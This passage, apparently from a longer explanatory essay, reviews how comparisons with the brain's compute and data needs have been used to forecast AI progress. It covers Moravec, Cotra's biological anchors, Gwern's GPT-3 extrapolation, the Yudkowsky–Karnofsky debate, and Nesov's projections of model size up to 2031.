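Several factors may together explain the gap. Size might reduce the data needed by a factor of about 10, better training methods might reduce it further, and inherited priors, physical experience and imagination might account for the rest. On this view, the most extreme comparisons are also unfair, because they compare an experienced person with an untrained network, or a whole brain with a small network in a car. Developers have had little reason to save data while text was plentiful, so they may have left many easy improvements unused. Most known improvements require extra compute, which would mean that human-like learning takes a lot of compute to reproduce.

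The combination is plausible, but nobody has shown that its parts add up to the total. The measured gains from size and training methods fall far short of it, and researchers have measured the effects of priors and imagination mainly in games. It's also unclear how much the parts overlap. For example, an ensemble is partly a way of using more parameters, and imagined practice may help mostly by making better use of what the learner already knows.

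Byrnes accepts that a brain could in principle be like a language model with 100 trillion parameters, and that its size would then explain its abilities and how little data it needs. He thinks this is the wrong account because brains work differently. They keep learning, while a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. They plan using learned predictions of what will happen. They also don't learn by directly copying someone else's output, the way a language model does when it learns to predict text. The small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

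Some of these differences may not matter much, since two learners can work differently and still need similar amounts of data. Byrnes's stronger argument is that current methods would fall short even with as much experience as a person has. He agrees that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with Waymo's whole dataset is unfair. Suppose instead that developers let a general learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gave it 30 hours behind the wheel. Byrnes says that no existing program would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it by now, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

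A defender of the combined explanation replied that such a program might be too large for a car's computer. They gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with some familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. Two years is still hundreds of times as long as a teenager's lessons, though much shorter than a childhood.

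## How brain comparisons have been used to forecast AI

Forecasters have used the brain's compute to predict when machines will match people since at least the 1980s. They estimate how much compute the brain's abilities take, project how much people will be able to afford in later years, and find the year in which the two figures meet. If affordable compute doubles every T years, the calculation is

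year = current year + T × log₂(compute needed ÷ compute affordable now)

Because the method uses a logarithm, even large errors in the brain estimate have a limited effect on the forecast date. If the estimate of what the brain needs is 1,000 times too low, the date moves by only about ten doubling times. The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time, T, because doubling T doubles the whole wait.

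### Moravec's forecasts

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹³ calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

Ten years later, Moravec (1998) raised his estimate tenfold, working from the retina. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* treated the retina as a device that checks a million patches of an image for edges and motion about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina would take 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure.

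Moravec found some support for his estimate of the brain's computing power in Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. He rated Deep Blue at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak evidence because nobody had measured that share.

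If a cheap computer in 1998 did 10⁹ instructions per second, cheap computers had to become 100,000 times as fast to match the brain, which takes 16.6 doublings. They would get there in 2015 if speed doubled every year, in 2023 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2031 if it doubled every two years. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines with the necessary power in the 2020s.

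The hardware became available about when Moravec predicted. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which sold for about $1,600 in 2022, comes close to his figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second. Supercomputers were ahead of his schedule. The fastest one in 2010 performed more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, over 100 times the figure in *Mind Children*, but no program that year came close to human intelligence. Moravec had argued that AI improves as fast as researchers' machines do, but his calculation included only the compute needed to run a mind and omitted the compute needed to train one.

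### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR, based her forecast on the compute needed to train a model. In the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when developers would be able to afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report first estimates how much compute this would take with the methods of 2020. It gives six estimates, each starting from a biological quantity, which for three of them is the brain's FLOP/s.

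The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because models already needed far more data than people do and partly because children may inherit useful priors.

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total compute of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one was no more powerful than a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

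Three more anchors assume a neural network that runs on about ten times the brain's compute, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. Networks of the time used between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter to process each input, and Cotra assumed that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Dividing 10¹⁶ FLOP/s by about 30, near the middle of the resulting range of FLOP/s per parameter, gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cotra observed that this is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The match is partly a result of the assumed 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, which Cotra chose in part because synapses carry 0.1 to 2 signals a second.

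The three anchors differ in their effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model has helped. When a model predicts the next word, it gets feedback at once. When it learns to run a business, feedback may take years. Training compute is then

FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows roughly as the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. Cotra's median of 10³¹ FLOP corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³ data points with a typical short horizon of 32 seconds.

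The last anchor keeps the brain's compute but uses the human genome's 750 million bytes as the parameter count. It also assumes horizons of one year or more, on the theory that each evolutionary change took a generation to test.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
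| Neural network, medium horizon (hours to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (months to years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10,000 times the brain's total because Cotra also cut off the low end of the range. She argued that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained such a model and made a fortune.

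Horizon length was her largest uncertainty. A model has to learn skills on many timescales, and the average horizon depends on how much of its training data must come from the longer ones. Suppose the timescales run from one second to about 32 years, each ten times the last. If 80% of the data goes to the shortest timescale, 80% of the remainder to the next, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long.

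The other half of the forecast projects what developers can afford. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

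Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, says the forecasting model's results were close to her overall view in 2020. By 2022 she had moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040, and the date by which she gave it a 15% chance from 2036 to 2030. One reason was that AI might transform the world by automating AI research, and training it to do so could require less training over long horizons.

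### Why the median came out late

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traced most of the error in Cotra's forecast to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, based mainly on a study of image classifiers. Epoch AI's later data suggest they improved by about 200% a year, a threefold gain. Combined with growth in physical compute, that rate implies that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Alexander attributes to the forecast.

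This difference in growth rates matters more than the choice of anchor. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor required 10¹¹ times as much. Training compute would reach that level in 2040 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. The evolution anchor requires three million times more compute than the medium-horizon anchor, and its dates are 2051 and 2037. Faster growth would therefore reach the evolution anchor three years before slower growth reached the medium-horizon one. Cotra's own dates were later than this calculation implies because she expected growth to slow down. It may still do so, since spending cannot keep multiplying indefinitely.

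Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. Alexander credits nost with noticing that such an elaborate forecast could depend on one or two guesses, though nost mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had complained that the model used single values for its growth rates instead of ranges. Ranges would have given more weight to early dates.

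With updated inputs, a related model by Tom Davidson gives 2030. This is a fair defence of the calculation's structure but only a limited success, because the inputs were corrected after people could see how fast AI was improving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, recalls getting a median of about 2030 by changing the inputs to Cotra's spreadsheet in 2020. A critic replied that if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition determines the result. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions. In a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, a reviewer compares Cotra's framework to a climate model and argues that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can add that assumption. This flexibility makes the framework useful for finding where people disagree, but also harder to prove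 wrong.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* projected a human-level model from GPT-3's loss, without an estimate of the brain's compute. The formula that OpenAI fitted to the GPT-3 models was

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each worth 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. Gwern assumed that people have half that loss, about 0.86, and solved for C. The answer was 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of roughly $10 trillion in 2020. If the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, as they had for some years, they would get there around 2027. If the cost of a given result merely halved every 16 months, the bill would fall to $1 billion by about 2038.

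Gwern called this extrapolation irresponsible, and the formula does not support it well. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their compute and data trends would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, three times GPT-3's compute, so one of them had to fail near there. The corrected Chinchilla fit has an unavoidable loss of 1.82, so by that formula no amount of compute would bring the loss to 0.86, though the fit used different text and a different tokenizer.

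A parameter count is even harder to read off GPT-3's curve, because it depends on which scaling law the forecaster uses. Kaplan and colleagues advised making models 5.5 times as large for every tenfold increase in compute, which would give Gwern's human-level model about 9 quadrillion parameters, some 40 times the number of synapses in the brain. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would suit a model with 76 trillion parameters, well under the synapse count.

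In the December 2020 post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden used the benchmark scores of the eight GPT-3 models to project the scores of larger models, which avoided the need to guess a human loss. He thought that models would more likely than not come close to the maximum scores with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's training compute. This implied a model size near Cotra's median parameter count, which he took as some evidence for that estimate. He did not think near-perfect scores would be enough to automate most of the economy.

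Benchmark scores have an upper limit and must level off, but data from the lower part of a curve can't determine where. As nost had argued, few-shot scores also mix a model's ability with its skill at inferring what the tester wants. In this case, scores rose with far less compute than Finnveden had projected. GPT-4 took about 70 times GPT-3's compute, by Ord's figures, and raised the score on HellaSwag, one of GPT-3's benchmarks, from 79% to 95%. Better training methods helped, though he had allowed for some improvement of that kind. Benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a model needs to be as large as a brain.

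### Whether the brain can anchor a date

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected brain comparisons as a way to forecast AI. He argued that brains and machines use compute so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would have forecast human-level AI for the year in which engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the arrival of human-level AI depends on how people search for a working design, and that search has little in common with evolution or the way a child learns.

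Cotra's figures give this some support. The median compute estimate for the long-horizon network is 10¹⁴ times the compute of one human lifetime, so most of the estimate comes from assumptions about machine learning rather than from the biological quantity.

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a better method long before they could afford the brute-force one, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he did not offer his own. In his view, people can often tell that a technology is coming, but they can almost never tell when until perhaps two years before it arrives.

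Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report doesn't make. The report estimates when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous network with the methods of 2020, but it doesn't assume they will build it that way. If they find a cheaper way first, transformative AI would arrive earlier, so the estimate is a rough upper limit on the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method on those grounds while agreeing with most of the specific complaints he had heard.

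Treating the result as an upper limit answers Yudkowsky's point about better methods, since a shortcut would only reduce the compute needed. It doesn't fully answer the point about how differently brains and machines use compute. If current methods can't produce the necessary abilities at any scale, the limit is too low, and Cotra gave that kind of failure only a 10% chance. People also used the result as more than a limit. Cotra's overall probabilities in 2020 were close to the model's, and an upper limit alone would not justify putting the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as low as 15%.

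In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo defended a weaker use of the brain comparison through an analogy with birds. Before the first aeroplanes, a sceptic could have argued that engineers wouldn't match birds soon because birds were complicated, poorly understood and efficient. Birds were all of these things, but aeroplanes still flew once engines produced enough power for their weight. Engineers didn't have to copy feathers or flapping, and their machines needed far more fuel. Kokotajlo concluded that the brain's complexity is weak evidence against AI arriving soon after developers can train brain-sized networks for as long as a human lifetime.

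The comparison with flight is a good argument against the claim that engineers must understand the brain before they can build AI. It is weaker as a way to forecast a date, because power-to-weight ratio is known from physics to be the quantity that limits flight, and there is no equivalent theory showing that parameters or compute limit intelligence. Yudkowsky could accept everything Kokotajlo wrote about birds and still ask why the threshold should be one brain rather than a hundredth of a brain or a thousand brains.

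Alexander finds that each side of the debate was partly right. Yudkowsky's preference for earlier dates looks good so far, but the break with existing methods that he expected has not come. Reasoning models, the largest change, extended the old approach. Progress has stayed measurable in effective compute, as Cotra assumed.

### The record by late 2026

For the neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about 300 trillion parameters. Li's revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, about one-sixtieth of that figure. AI has now solved famous open problems in mathematics, and models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so Cotra's requirement could still be right for the full range of human work. But for much of mathematics and programming, a model evidently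 doesn't need as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

In 2022, soon after Chinchilla, a commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* predicted that models much smaller than a brain might match people, because developers can easily get more text. Evolution had to rely on size, the commenter argued, because doubling an animal's data means doubling its lifespan or the speed of its neurons. Others replied that learning quickly from little data is most of what makes people intelligent, and that a larger model would still be better at it. Results so far support the commenter's prediction for many tasks. The claim about larger models is untested, because models still learn from vastly more text than people do and nobody has trained a brain-sized model on only as much data as a person gets.

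The anchors can also be checked against the compute developers have used. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that equals 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, or about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Gwern said a human-level model would need almost exactly this much, and the timing is close to the earlier of his two dates. The agreement is partly luck. If efficiency has instead grown sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the figure would be 64 times larger. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the model's loss on ordinary text, either.

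Assuming the threefold rate, developers have passed the lifetime anchor's median by a factor of about 70 without producing transformative AI, and are short of the short-horizon median by a factor of 15. Assuming the sixfold rate, they have passed the short-horizon median too. They have not reached the longer-horizon, genome or evolution anchors at either rate, so no one can tell from current models whether any of those anchors was right.

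Cotra's horizon is how long a learner waits for feedback in training, which can be much shorter than the tasks it later performs. The short horizon could therefore still be right even though models can already do tasks that take people hours, which Alexander takes to rule it out. Models get most of their training from next-token prediction, where feedback is immediate, and reinforcement learning adds longer exercises. Their ability to work for hours is evidence for Cotra's suggestion that skills learned over short horizons carry over to long ones, though it is unclear how far. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reports that AI systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but that none is close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she expects would expose their poor reliability and judgement.

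Cotra still uses the brain there to compare how efficiently people and models learn a video game. Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which she thinks is not very far from the time a ten-year-old would need. She puts the child's brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a frontier model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and concludes that the model learns the game much more efficiently. At that rate, the child's brain performs 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 50 hours, and the model would have to process 450 million tokens to use as much. This comparison leaves out what each had learned beforehand. By the age of ten, the child's brain has performed about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, probably far less than the model's training took.

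Her own predictions have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Her January 2026 forecasts for software already looked much too conservative by March (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

Forecasters can now extrapolate from measured ability, which is a better basis than a comparison with the brain. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete, and the AI Futures Project uses this to estimate how much effective compute an automated programmer will take. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. The calculation still has the form that Moravec used, but the compute requirement now comes from a trend in measured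 ability instead of from the brain.

### When models may reach 100 trillion parameters

Nesov has projected the size of the largest models up to 2031 from the hardware that companies are likely to have. Memory is one limit, because a model spread over too many machines becomes too slow to use. Nvidia's planned Kyber racks, with 110 terabytes of fast memory each, could each hold about 110 trillion parameters if half the memory went to weights and each parameter took half a byte. Nesov calculates that four such racks could serve a model with 442 trillion parameters at an acceptable speed.

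Training compute is the tighter limit from 2028. Nesov assumes that year's largest model will be trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and have a mixture-of-experts design that uses one-thirtieth of its parameters for each token. Such models train best with about 240 tokens per active parameter. The 6ND rule then gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 900 trillion tokens. But Nesov expects only 200 trillion unique tokens to be available, so developers would repeat text and enlarge the model. The larger model would have 7.9 trillion active parameters and about 240 trillion in total.

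| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

On these figures, total parameters pass both 100 trillion and the working figure of 200 trillion synapses in 2028, but active parameters don't reach 100 trillion by 2031.

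The starting point may be too high. Li's estimates for the best models of 2026 are about half, or less, of Nesov's 10 trillion parameters, and Kaplan has since put the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP. However, a lower starting point would not change the date much. If training compute were ten times lower throughout, the same method would give about 40 trillion parameters in 2028 and 120 trillion in 2029. A delay to the Kyber racks, which one reader of the projection thought likely, would also affect the date, as would a decision to keep models small to reduce running costs.

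If Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 is right, the largest models grew about 1.7-fold a year between 2020, when GPT-3 had 175 billion, and 2026. At that rate, they would reach 100 trillion around 2032, later than Nesov expects. He expects a jump in 2028, mostly because models would use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, but developers may not find that worthwhile when text is scarce.

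Nesov's model for 2028 would have about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but it would train on 200 trillion different tokens, roughly 700,000 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood. Building it, even on schedule, would therefore not test Gwern's proposal or explain how people learn from so little.
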